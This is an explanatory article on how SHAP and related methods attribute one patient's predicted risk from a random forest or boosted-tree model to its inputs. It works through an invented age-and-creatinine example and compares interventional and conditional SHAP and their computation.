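# Explaining a Single Patient's Prediction from a Random Forest or Other Tree Ensemble

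## Tree ensembles, risk scores and what an explanation of one prediction is

Random forests and gradient-boosted trees are tree ensembles, statistical models that predict an outcome by combining the outputs of many decision trees. Researchers and hospitals use them to estimate a patient's risk of death, a complication or a long stay, mostly from tabular data such as age, diagnoses, blood results and earlier admissions. A person can read one small tree but not five hundred at once, so analysts explain an ensemble's predictions after the fact, using a separate method that takes the finished model and one patient's data and returns a short account of the prediction.

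Tree ensembles are popular because they are often accurate. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, compared gradient-boosted trees with linear models and neural networks on three medical datasets, and the boosted trees were the most accurate on all three. Newer kinds of neural network for tabular data have appeared since, but *OmniTabBench* (2026), a large comparison of tabular models, still describes boosted trees as a strong competitor.

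### From one tree to many

A decision tree sorts patients into groups by a series of yes-or-no splits and gives everyone in a final group, or leaf, the same prediction. For example, an invented model predicts the risk of a serious complication in hospital from two inputs, A and C. A means the patient is aged 75 or over, and C means a raised level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly. Half of all patients have A, half have C, and the two are independent, so a quarter of patients fall into each combination.

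Tree 1 splits on age first. Patients under 75 land in a leaf with a risk of 0.10. The tree splits patients 75 or over again on creatinine, giving a risk of 0.30 if it is normal and 0.70 if it is raised. In a real tree, each leaf value would be the share of training patients in that leaf who had the complication. The training algorithm chooses each split by trying many candidates and keeping the one that best separates patients with the complication from those without it. Creatinine affects the prediction in Tree 1 only if the patient is 75 or over. Statisticians call this an interaction, and trees pick up interactions without anyone specifying them.

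Single trees are mediocre predictors. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduced the random forest, which improves on single trees by growing many trees that differ at random. For each tree, the algorithm draws a new training set from the original patients with replacement, so some patients appear more than once and about a third do not appear at all. At each split, it considers only a small random selection of the inputs. The forest then predicts the class that most trees predict or, for a numerical output, the average over the trees. Risk models commonly use the average.

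The randomness has a purpose. Averaging many copies of the same tree would achieve nothing, since they would all make the same errors. For numerical predictions, Breiman proved that if each tree is right on average, then

error of the forest ≤ ρ × average error of a single tree,

where the errors are mean squared errors and ρ is the correlation between the errors of different trees. With ρ at 0.5, the forest's error is at most half that of a typical tree. The practical gain varies a good deal. In another comparison that Breiman published in 2001, a forest cut the error rate on a breast cancer dataset from 5.9% to 2.9%, but on a diabetes dataset only from 25.3% to 24.2%.

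The invented model is a forest of two trees. Tree 2 uses creatinine alone and gives 0.10 without C and 0.50 with it.

| Patient | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A only | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| C only | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Both A and C | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The patient whose prediction needs explaining has both, and so a predicted risk of 0.60. The average prediction over all patients is 0.30.

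*Greedy Function Approximation* (Friedman, 2001) introduced gradient boosting, which builds its trees in sequence. The simplest version starts with the average outcome as the prediction for every patient. It then repeatedly computes the error that remains for each training patient, fits a small tree to those errors and adds that tree's output to the prediction. Suppose a patient had the complication (an outcome of 1) and the current prediction is 0.30, so the remaining error is 0.70. If the next tree puts this patient in a leaf with a value of 0.20, the prediction rises to 0.50, and the following tree is fitted to the remaining error of 0.50. Unlike a tree in a random forest, which is a complete, if crude, predictor, a late tree in a boosted model only corrects the sum of all the trees before it, so its leaf values mean very little alone.

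### Probabilities and log-odds

For yes-or-no outcomes, boosted trees usually do not add up probabilities, since a sum of corrections could easily pass 1 or fall below 0. They add up log-odds. If p is the probability of the outcome, the log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value. A probability of 0.50 has log-odds of 0, and the invented patient's 0.60 has log-odds of about 0.41. To return from a total F to a probability, the software computes

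p = 1 / (1 + e^(−F)),

which is the conversion in scikit-learn's *Ensembles*, the guide to a widely used Python library. (Friedman's original version works with half the log-odds, so the exponent there is −2F.)

An explanation looks different on the probability scale than on the log-odds scale. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a risk of 0.10 to 0.23, but a risk of 0.50 to 0.73. In the invented model, raised creatinine adds 0.20 to a younger patient's predicted probability and 0.40 to an older patient's, which is twice as much. In log-odds, the same increases are 1.35 and 1.79, so the older patient's is only about a third larger. Both scales are valid, but readers can't interpret a contribution of "+0.4" without knowing which one it is on.

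Some models output scores that are neither probabilities nor log-odds. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) includes a sample explanation for a doctor in which the patient has a score of 0.565 and is classified as sick because the score is above zero. A doctor who read that score as a 56.5% risk would be wrong.

### Why the decision paths are not a reason

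Reporting the patient's path through each tree explains the invented model's prediction well enough. In Tree 1, the patient is 75 or over with raised creatinine, which gives 0.70. In Tree 2, creatinine is raised, which gives 0.50. The model averages the two to get 0.60, and this is a complete account of how it reached its prediction.

The worked examples in scikit-learn's guide use up to 500 trees. If each tree is six splits deep, one patient's prediction depends on up to 3,000 comparisons. The same input will appear hundreds of times with slightly different cut-offs, raising the prediction in some places and lowering it in others, often only in combination with the tree's earlier splits. A list of these comparisons would be complete and accurate but useless to a doctor. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and forests an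 F, and called tracing a vote through 100 trees "a Herculean task". Lundberg and colleagues also dismiss the decision path as an explanation for models with many trees.

Anyone with the model file can inspect every split in a tree ensemble, but there are too many to take in, so an explanation method summarizes them and leaves things out. A common kind of summary is attribution, which gives each input one number for its share in the difference between the patient's prediction and a baseline, usually the average prediction. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, show an attribution for a random forest trained on 1,189 heart disease records. For the patient they call Patient 22, the type of chest pain lowered the predicted risk by 0.15 and the slope of one segment of the electrocardiogram raised it by 0.14. Together with the smaller contributions,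 these put the prediction 0.19 below the average.

### One patient or the whole population

Patient 22's figures are a local explanation because they concern one prediction. A global explanation describes the model over a whole population, for instance by ranking the inputs. The two can easily differ. In the invented model, patients with raised creatinine have an average prediction of 0.45 and the rest 0.15, a gap of 0.30. The corresponding gap for age is 0.20, so creatinine ranks first globally. In the same model, an 80-year-old patient with normal creatinine has a prediction of 0.20. Telling this patient's doctor that raised creatinine is the model's leading risk factor would be true, but it would not explain the patient's prediction.

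Conversely, an input can matter enormously for a few patients but rank low on average because so few people have it. Lundberg and colleagues found such risk factors for death in data on 14,407 people from the general US population by computing local explanations for everyone and examining them together. Although local explanations can be combined into a global picture, one patient's explanation cannot be recovered from a global ranking.

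Explanation methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. A model-agnostic method needs only inputs and outputs. It runs the model on altered patient data and records the predictions. SHAP, partial dependence curves and surrogate trees are all model-agnostic. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide the gap between a prediction and the baseline among the inputs. A partial dependence curve shows the average prediction as one input is set to each of its possible values for every patient. A surrogate tree is a small decision tree trained to imitate the ensemble. None of these definitions depends on the model's internal structure, so all three would apply equally well to a neural network.

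Tree-specific methods use the splits and leaves themselves. One example is impurity-based importance, which adds up how much the splits on each input helped to separate the outcomes during training. It is purely global and doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers risk. TreeSHAP is a tree-specific way of computing the SHAP value, whose definition is model-agnostic. Padmanabhan and colleagues can therefore list SHAP among the model-agnostic methods, and Lundberg and colleagues can present TreeExplainer, their SHAP program for trees, as an alternative to such methods, without contradicting each other.

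### Explanations in medical practice

Tree ensembles are common in medical research, but explanations of them are less common. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (Dong, Ke and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 190 studies that used health records to predict how patients fare after surgery. Random forests appeared in 115 of them and XGBoost, a popular program for gradient boosting, in 64. Only 56 studies (29.5%) reported any explainability method. Of those, 16 used impurity-based importance and 26 used SHAP, the most common method, which therefore appeared in fewer than one in seven of all the studies reviewed. The literature search ended in June 2023, so the share may well be higher now.

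Only 39 of the 190 studies in the review reported on calibration, which is whether, for example, about 60 in every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 60% go on to have the outcome. An explanation accounts for the risk the model predicted, so it can be faithful to the model even when that risk is wrong.

*Predicting onward care needs at admission to reduce discharge delay* (Duckworth, Burns and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built at University Hospital Southampton that comes with patient-level explanations. The model predicts at admission which of four discharge pathways a patient will need, from Pathway 0 (no further care) to Pathway 3 (long-term intensive care). The team used XGBoost on 51,754 hospital stays and TreeExplainer to attribute each prediction to its inputs. On patients whose records were not used in training, the model scored 0.845, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect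 ranking of patients.

They sensibly propose using the explanations only to show staff which part of a patient's record to check, leaving the judgement to staff. If the model unexpectedly predicts Pathway 3 and the explanation shows that discharge history weighed heavily, staff would open that history. They may find that the patient went home last time with a lower level of support and now needs more. So far this is a proposal, as the study was retrospective and covered one site, and its model was not yet part of any clinical system.

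The Southampton study's main results on explanation are also global. Patient history was the most important group of inputs across the cohort. But by the study's counts, about 70% of the stays had no earlier discharge on record, and for those patients discharge history can enter the prediction only as a blank.

### Three questions about one prediction

A doctor who sees a predicted risk of 0.60 and asks "why?" could be asking at least three things: which inputs the model used to produce it, how the model's output would change if one of the inputs were different, or what would happen to the patient after a treatment.

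Padmanabhan and colleagues match clinical questions to methods in a table. They recommend SHAP or LIME (which fits a simple model to the ensemble's behaviour around one patient) to explain why a specific patient received a prediction. They recommend partial dependence curves and their single-patient counterparts, ICE curves, to show how changing one variable affects predicted risk. The table rightly has no row for the effect of a treatment, since they also warn that all these explanations describe associations the model has learned, not causes.

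An explanation of which inputs the model used may not show how its output would change. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* gives an example in one of its sample cards for a doctor, where the plotted SHAP values vary so widely that they cannot be related to how the prediction behaves.

Mistaking an explanation of the model for a fact about the patient is worse, because people may act on it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, name the confusion of attributions with causal effects as a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields. In a harmless example from Southampton, the year of admission was an important input, which Duckworth and colleagues put down to hospital policy and the disruption of the pandemic. The model did use the year, but nobody would conclude that a patient needs less care if admitted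 in a different one.

The mistake is easier to make with creatinine. Changing C from present to absent for the invented patient lowers the model's output from 0.60 to 0.20. If a doctor gives fluids and the creatinine reading returns to normal, the model would again produce 0.20. But it learned that figure from older patients whose creatinine was normal when they were admitted, and they may differ from patients whose reading has just been brought down. It would take a trial or a careful causal analysis to determine whether this patient's risk has fallen by 40 percentage points, or at all.

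Even identifying which inputs the model used is difficult. Removing creatinine lowers the prediction by 0.40, and removing age instead lowers it by 0.30. These drops add up to 0.70, more than the whole prediction, because age and creatinine interact in Tree 1. Compared with a patient who has neither factor, age alone adds 0.10, creatinine alone adds 0.20, and having both adds a further 0.20 that comes from neither input alone. Removing either input also removes this further 0.20, so adding the two drops counts it twice. A method that gives each input a single number therefore needs a rule for dividing joint effects among the inputs.

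## How SHAP divides one patient's predicted risk among the inputs

SHAP divides joint effects using a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for cooperative games, in which several players earn a payoff together and need to split it. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's share is how much profit rises when that employee joins, averaged over the groups of colleagues who might already be there. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It treats the inputs as the players and the gap between a patient's prediction and the baseline as the payoff.

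### The calculation

The invented model can't run without a creatinine value, so SHAP fills in an unknown input with values from the background data and averages the resulting predictions. The averages below are for the invented patient, who has both A (age 75 or over) and C (raised creatinine), with all patients as the background.

| Known about the patient | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 |
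| Age only | 0.40 |
| Creatinine only | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.60 |

The 0.40, for example, is midway between the predictions for an older patient with normal creatinine (0.20) and one with raised creatinine (0.60).

Learning the patient's age first raises the average prediction by 0.10, from 0.30 to 0.40. Learning it after creatinine raises the average by 0.15, from 0.45 to 0.60. SHAP takes the mean of these two increases, so age receives 0.125. Creatinine adds 0.15 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, so it receives 0.175. The two values add up to 0.30, the difference between the baseline of 0.30 and the patient's predicted risk of 0.60.

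For any number of inputs n, the attribution φᵢ of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty group. |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and v(S) is the average prediction when only those inputs are known. The second bracket is the change in that average on learning input i as well.

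The first bracket is a weight (3!, for example, means 3 × 2 × 1). Sarpong and Commey explain that it is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i when the inputs arrive in random order. With two inputs, both weights are 1/2. With three, the weight is 1/3 if i arrives first, 1/3 if it arrives last, and 1/6 for each of the two ways it can arrive second. The number of groups doubles with every added input, so a model with 20 inputs has over a million values of v, and practical software needs shortcuts.

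### Why this rule and no other

A joint effect could be divided in other ways, such as giving all of it to the input with the larger effect of its own. Shapley proved that averaging over orders is the only rule with four particular properties, each of which has a fairly plain meaning for a patient.

Local accuracy, which game theorists call efficiency, means that the baseline and the attributions add up to the prediction. Here, 0.30 + 0.125 + 0.175 = 0.60. Symmetry means that two inputs receive the same attribution if they add the same amount to every group. For example, if diabetes and smoking always change a patient's average prediction by the same amount, they receive equal attributions regardless of their order in the data file. The null player property means that an input that never adds anything to any group receives an attribution of 0.

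*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) explains linearity as meaning that an ensemble's Shapley values are combinations of its members' values. In the invented forest, tree 1 gives the patient a risk of 0.70, which is the baseline of 0.30 plus 0.25 for age and 0.15 for creatinine. Tree 2 uses only creatinine, which receives 0.20. Averaging the two trees gives 0.125 for age and 0.175 for creatinine, as before.

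The proof of uniqueness, which Sarpong and Commey outline, works by breaking the payoff into simple pieces. For the invented patient there are three: 0.10 gained whenever age is known, 0.15 gained whenever creatinine is known, and a further 0.05 gained only when both are. Creatinine is a null player in the age piece, so age must take all of the 0.10. For the same reason creatinine takes all of the 0.15. Symmetry and local accuracy force an even split of the last piece, 0.025 each, and linearity then requires adding the pieces up. This again gives 0.125 and 0.175, without leaving any choice along the way. (The joint effect was 0.20 in comparison with a patient who has neither factor. It is smaller here because many background patients already have one or both.)

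Lundberg and Lee used a different list of properties: local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that an input treated as absent gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that an input's attribution can't fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves that exactly one explanation satisfies these three properties.

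These theorems determine how to divide the payoff only once v is fixed, and an analyst can define v in several ways. They therefore don't show that a prediction has one correct explanation, although people sometimes take them to. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that different definitions give very different attributions, and that a case can be made for each as the unique one. The main choices in defining v are the background patients, the output scale and how to treat related inputs.

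### Reading a waterfall plot

Software often shows one patient's SHAP values as a waterfall plot. The horizontal axis is the model's output, and each row is one input, usually labelled with the patient's value. A bar points right if the input raises the prediction and left if it lowers it. The bottom bar starts at the baseline, each bar above it starts where the previous one ended, and the top bar ends at the patient's prediction. The longest bars are normally at the top, and the smallest contributions are often combined in one row.

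For the invented patient, the age bar runs from 0.30 to 0.425 and the creatinine bar from 0.425 to 0.60. The age bar's length is a mean over both orders of adding the inputs, so the 0.425 where the bars meet is neither a prediction for any patient nor the average prediction for patients of this age, which is 0.40. A similar diagram in Lundberg and Lee's paper shows a single order, so its intermediate points are actual average predictions. Lundberg and Lee warn that the order matters when the model is non-linear or the inputs depend on one another.

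Readers can easily pay too much attention to the longest bars. In the heart disease example from Padmanabhan and colleagues, the two largest contributions for Patient 22 nearly cancel, so the smaller ones together must account for about 0.18 of the 0.19 by which the prediction falls below the average. A doctor who read only the top two rows would miss almost all of the reason for the low prediction.

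A bar also does not show how the prediction would change without that input. The creatinine bar is 0.175 long, but changing raised creatinine to normal lowers the model's output by 0.40.

### Compared with whom?

An attribution explains a difference, so it depends on whom the patient is compared with. For the kind of SHAP used so far, Merrick and Taly (2019) prove in *The Explanation Game* that the attributions can be found by comparing the patient with each background patient separately and averaging the results. The invented background has four kinds of patient in equal numbers.

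| Background patient | That patient's prediction | Age receives | Creatinine receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| A only | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 |
| C only | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Both A and C | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.175 |

Now suppose the hospital uses only patients aged 75 or over as the background. This leaves the rows for "A only" and "Both A and C". The baseline rises to 0.40, age receives 0 and creatinine receives 0.20. The patient, the model and the prediction are unchanged. Age still raises the predicted risk, but it can't explain why this patient's prediction differs from those of other patients aged 75 or over.

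Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, trained a neural network to predict death within fifteen years from NHANES I, an early round of a US national health survey, and explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man. When they compared him with the general population, his age and sex contributed most to the prediction. When they compared him with other older men, sex no longer contributed, age mattered less and physical activity mattered much more, because he was active and older people are on average less active than the whole population. They recommend choosing background groups by characteristics that people can't change, such as age and sex. This is sensible if the reader wants to know what sets this man apart from his peers, but it would mislead a reader who took a small bar for age to mean that age hardly affects the model's prediction.

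The choice of comparison group also changed the explanation of a tree ensemble's prediction. Merrick and Taly trained boosted trees to predict loan defaults and explained a rejected application with a score of 0.28. The applicant's credit score, income and debt ratio each received 0.00 to two decimal places when the application was compared with all applications, but 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 when it was compared only with accepted ones. A rejected applicant presumably wants the second comparison, since other rejected applications are irrelevant. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) connects this to social-science research which found that people normally explain things to each other through contrasts.

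Averaging over a mixed background can also hide large effects. Merrick and Taly explained a boosted-tree model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in one hour. The hour of the day received an average attribution of only 3 rentals, but it had the largest attribution of any input in over 60% of the individual comparisons. Its attributions were positive in some comparisons and negative in others, so they mostly cancelled out. A patient's near-zero attribution could arise in the same way, so it is not good evidence that the model ignored the input.

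The method in *Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2022) tailors the comparison group to what the person asking believes and wants. In an example built on data from 442 people with diabetes, two imaginary patients, Bert and Ernie, have identical records and the same prediction of disease progression. Bert won't give up carbohydrates and Ernie won't give up fat, so the method compares them with different groups. Body mass index then receives 94.9 for Bert and 42.6 for Ernie, while blood pressure receives 29.2 for Bert and 66.9 for Ernie.

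Watson counts this as an advantage, since each patient gets an explanation suited to a diet he might follow. The arithmetic is hard to fault, but neither explanation is evidence that the diet would work. If the screen doesn't show the comparison group, a doctor who sees both patients can't tell why their explanations differ.

### Probability or log-odds?

The output scale also changes v. In log-odds, the average output over the invented patients is about −1.01 and the patient's output is 0.41. Repeating the calculation on this scale gives about 0.57 to age and 0.84 to creatinine. These values are larger than 0.125 and 0.175 only because the units differ, and creatinine's share of the total rises only from 58% to 60%.

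The change of scale has more effect for other patients. A patient under 75 with raised creatinine has a predicted risk of 0.30, the same as the baseline. On the probability scale, age receives −0.125 and creatinine +0.125, which cancel. On the log-odds scale, age receives −0.57 and creatinine +0.73, so the same patient comes out above average. This happens because the log-odds baseline is the average of the log-odds, −1.01, which converts to a probability of about 0.27 rather than 0.30.

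Because SHAP values are linear in the model, the attributions of single trees are easiest to combine on the scale the model uses to combine the trees. This is usually probability for a random forest and log-odds for a boosted model. Watson notes that explanations of classifiers typically use log-odds, while Chen, Lundberg and Lee remark that non-technical collaborators often find probabilities easier.

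*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) offers a compromise in one plot, with a probability axis printed above the log-odds axis used to compute the attributions. Readers can then find the predicted risk directly, though they still can't read the bars as percentage points. The plot should show both the chosen scale and the background group, because together they define the question being answered. For example, "Why is this patient's risk 30 percentage points above the average for all patients?" has a different answer from "Why are this patient's log-odds above the average for older patients?"

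### Inputs that go together

Age and creatinine are independent in the invented data, so knowing one doesn't help us fill in the other. Real blood results are rarely independent. Suppose the hospital also records whether urea, another waste product that the kidneys clear, is raised (U). In the invented data U always equals C, and the model doesn't use U. If we know only that the patient's urea is raised, we have to decide what to assume about creatinine.

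Interventional SHAP ignores the connection. It keeps the patient's known values and takes the unknown ones from background patients, whoever they are:

v(S) = average of f(the patient's values for S, background values for the rest),

where f is the model. Despite its name, it has nothing to do with treating the patient. The intervention is on the numbers entered into the model, and Chen, Covert and colleagues prefer the name "marginal" to avoid this confusion.

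Conditional SHAP uses the connection. It averages over patients who share the known values:

v(S) = average of f over patients whose values for S match the patient's.

The two forms give different explanations of the invented patient's 0.60.

| | Age | Creatinine | Urea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | 0.125 | 0.175 | 0 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.133 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Under the conditional form, learning that urea is raised also reveals that creatinine is raised, so the average prediction moves from 0.30 to 0.45, just as if we had learned creatinine. Whichever of the two comes first is credited with the whole change and the other adds nothing, so their attributions are equal. Including urea in the explanation also changes the attribution of age, even though the model doesn't use urea and age is unrelated to it. Age adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.15 otherwise, and with three inputs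 it comes first in only a third of the orders instead of half.

Urea gets credit even though the model doesn't use it. This doesn't strictly break the null player property, because the property concerns v, and learning urea changes v under the conditional form. But most people who hear that unused inputs get zero will take "unused" to mean unused by the model, and only interventional SHAP guarantees zero for those inputs.

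### The argument for the interventional form

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the conditional form. Because conditional averages are hard to compute, they approximated them by assuming that the inputs were independent, which in practice produces the interventional form. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that SHAP should have been defined in the interventional form in the first place.

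The argument that the interventional average is the correct one starts from the difference between the patient's actual creatinine and the number in the model's creatinine field. Creatinine and urea rise together in the body when the kidneys are failing, but their fields in the model can be set separately, and the model's output depends only on its fields. To find out how much the creatinine field matters, we should therefore set it and let the others vary as they ordinarily do. If we instead look only at patients who happen to have raised creatinine, the other fields change too, and we mix their effects with creatinine's. This argument doesn't require knowing what causes what in the patient.

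Their simplest example has two inputs that are always equal and a model that outputs the first. When both are 1, the output is 1 and the baseline is 0.5. Conditional SHAP gives 0.25 to each input, including the one the model ignores, while interventional SHAP gives the full 0.5 to the first. In their simulations, interventional values came closer to the correct answer, but these results are weaker evidence than they seem. The models were linear, and the attribution counted as correct was an input's coefficient times its distance from its average, which is exactly what interventional SHAP computes for a linear model.

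Conditional SHAP can also credit unused inputs on real data. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to the diabetes data that Watson later used. The model ignored seven of the ten inputs, but conditional SHAP gave all seven non-zero attributions. This could do real harm in an audit. Merrick and Taly describe a hiring model that recommends every man and no woman who applies, and most of the men are also good lifters. For a man who lifts well, conditional SHAP gives 0.05 each to sex and lifting ability. The interventional form gives 0.10 to sex and nothing to lifting ability, which is correct because the model uses only sex.

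Conditional SHAP is also difficult to calculate in practice, because a precise blood result may match no other patient in the data, leaving only the patient to average over. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every one of a patient's values is unique, the simplest version of conditional SHAP gives all inputs equal credit, whatever the model does. Analysts can instead average over similar patients, which requires them to define "similar", or train a second model to estimate the conditional averages. The second model is hard to check because, as Chen, Covert and colleagues note, the true averages are almost never known.

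### The argument for the conditional form

Interventional SHAP avoids these problems by running the model on patients who could not exist, such as one with raised creatinine and normal urea, a combination that never occurs in the data. This is harmless as long as the model ignores urea. But Tree 2 could just as easily have split on urea, since U and C are identical in the training data. The model would then make the same prediction as before for every real patient, but it would output 0.40 for an older patient with raised creatinine and normal urea, with no patient outcome to check it against.

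The interventional attributions for our patient would now be 0.125 for age, 0.075 for creatinine and 0.10 for urea. The two models make the same prediction for every possible patient, but their interventional explanations differ because their predictions differ on impossible combinations of inputs. The conditional attributions are the same for both models. I think this is the best reason to want the conditional form, because a doctor cares about kidney function rather than which of two interchangeable columns a tree uses. Michiels and colleagues also mention that someone can exploit a model's behaviour on impossible inputs to hide a bias from interventional explanations.

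They use a hospital example to support conditional SHAP. A model predicts heart attacks from high heart rate alone, but obesity and high heart rate tend to occur together. They argue that an explanation for an obese patient should give obesity some credit, because losing weight could lower the heart rate and therefore the predicted risk. In a court, by contrast, a model might predict reoffending from previous convictions alone, with race associated with those convictions. The defendant should be able to see that race played no direct part in the prediction.

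The court example is convincing. The hospital example depends on obesity raising the heart rate, which conditional SHAP cannot establish. If the two merely shared a cause, conditional SHAP would give obesity exactly the same credit, and losing weight might do nothing. Michiels and colleagues accept that their method relies on association, and that causal versions of the Shapley value need causal knowledge that is often unavailable.

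They also propose splitting each conditional attribution into a direct part and a part that comes through associated inputs. For the invented patient, creatinine's 0.083 would be entirely direct, and urea's 0.083 would be entirely indirect. The split removes the worst misunderstanding but gives the doctor a second set of numbers to read.

### Choosing by purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues conclude in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that neither form is always right. An analyst who wants to explain a particular model should use the interventional form, and one who wants to learn about relationships in the data may prefer the conditional form.

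They illustrate the difference with NHANES data on 25,535 people from 1999 to 2014. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, excluding body mass index (BMI). Interventional SHAP gave BMI no credit. When they included BMI in the conditional explanation, it received credit through its association with the other inputs, and the attributions of those inputs shrank. That credit would mislead someone checking which measurements the model uses. It would be useful for investigating whether the model has reconstructed a sensitive characteristic from other columns, though they admit that simply checking the correlations might work as well.

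Their two experiments each favour a different form. In the first, they explained a model of loan defaults and reset each applicant's highest-ranked inputs to their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster when the inputs were ranked by interventional SHAP. As Michiels and colleagues observe, this result was guaranteed because the model was linear, and for a linear model interventional SHAP measures exactly the effect of resetting an input to its average.

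In the second experiment, they took gene activity data from patients with leukaemia and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. A model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group missed some of the 40, and conditional SHAP recovered more of them by spreading credit within the groups. They ranked the genes over many patients, so the result doesn't show that conditional SHAP explained any one patient's prediction better. Interventional SHAP gave much the same result when they trained a different linear model that spreads its weight over correlated genes. That took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

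According to Chen, Janizek and colleagues, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* treats the existence of two answers as an irreconcilable problem for the whole approach. That seems too strong, because the two forms answer different questions and an analyst can say which question they mean. The interventional form is better for a doctor who asks which inputs the model used. It would correctly give the invented patient's urea a value of 0, but the doctor shouldn't conclude that urea is uninformative, since in that hospital it carries exactly the same information as creatinine.

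## Computing SHAP values from the structure of the trees

The invented patient's SHAP values took four average predictions to compute, but that number doubles with every added input. Lundberg and colleagues explained a kidney disease model with 333 inputs, which form more than 10^100 subsets, too many for any computer to work through one by one. SHAP software therefore either estimates the values from a sample of subsets or uses the structure of the trees to compute them exactly without listing every subset.

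### Estimating from a sample of subsets

Permutation SHAP follows the definition most directly. It draws random orders of the inputs, adds the patient's values one at a time in each order, and records how much the average prediction changes at each step. An input's estimated SHAP value is the average change in the prediction when that input is added, taken over the sampled orders.

A common refinement is to run each order in reverse as well. The invented patient has only two inputs, so one order and its reverse cover every possible order and give the exact values. *Shapley Values* (2025), an analysis of these sampling errors, shows that any such pair is exact whenever no interaction involves more than two inputs. A tree six splits deep can easily contain larger interactions, so real ensembles usually need many more samples.

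Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in their 2017 paper, turns the problem into a regression. It computes v(S), the average prediction when only the inputs in S are known, for a sample of subsets. It then finds the attributions φᵢ that minimize

Σ w(S) × [ v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ ]²,

where the outer sum runs over the sampled subsets, the inner sum runs over the inputs in S, and v(∅) is the baseline. All the attributions together must add up exactly to the prediction minus the baseline. The weight is

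w(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ],

where n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number in the subset and C(n, |S|) is how many subsets have that size. With ten inputs, a subset of one has a weight of 0.1 and a subset of five only 0.0014. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) explains that nearly empty and nearly full subsets are especially informative about the effect of adding or removing one input. The software usually evaluates those first and spends the rest of its budget on a random sample.

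For the invented patient, knowing age alone raises the average prediction by 0.10, and knowing creatinine alone raises it by 0.15. The attributions must add up to 0.30, which leaves 0.05 to divide between the two inputs. Both subsets have the same weight, so the regression splits the 0.05 equally, again giving 0.125 for age and 0.175 for creatinine.

Both methods give exact Shapley values if they cover every subset or order. Otherwise their estimates contain random error and differ somewhat between runs. Each subset requires one prediction per background patient, so explaining one patient with 2,000 subsets and 100 background patients takes 200,000 predictions. Some analysts save time by replacing the background patients with a few cluster averages. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that this changes the quantity the software estimates.

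Lundberg and colleagues calculated that low-noise estimates for their kidney disease experiments would take almost two days of processor time. They accept that sampling is often practical for a single patient. It becomes a burden when researchers want to explain a whole cohort.

### Sending one patient down the tree

TreeSHAP computes SHAP values without sampling subsets. Its path-dependent form doesn't need background data, because a trained tree usually stores how many training patients went down each branch. To find the average prediction for a given set of known inputs, we start at the top of the tree and follow the patient's branch at each split on a known input. When a split uses an unknown input, we follow both branches and average their predictions, weighted by the share of training patients who took each branch.

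Suppose the hospital trained Tree 1 on 400 patients, of whom 200 were 75 or over, and 100 of those 200 had raised creatinine. If we know only that our patient's creatinine is raised, half the weight goes to the leaf for patients under 75. The other half goes to the creatinine split and then, because we know the creatinine is raised, all of it goes to the 0.70 leaf. The weighted average of the leaf values is 0.40. The table gives the weight that reaches each leaf for every set of known inputs.

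| Known | Under 75 (risk 0.10) | 75 or over, normal creatinine (0.30) | 75 or over, raised creatinine (0.70) | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Age only | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Creatinine only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |

Age adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so it receives the average, 0.25. Creatinine adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, so it receives 0.15. Both values match the attributions found for Tree 1.

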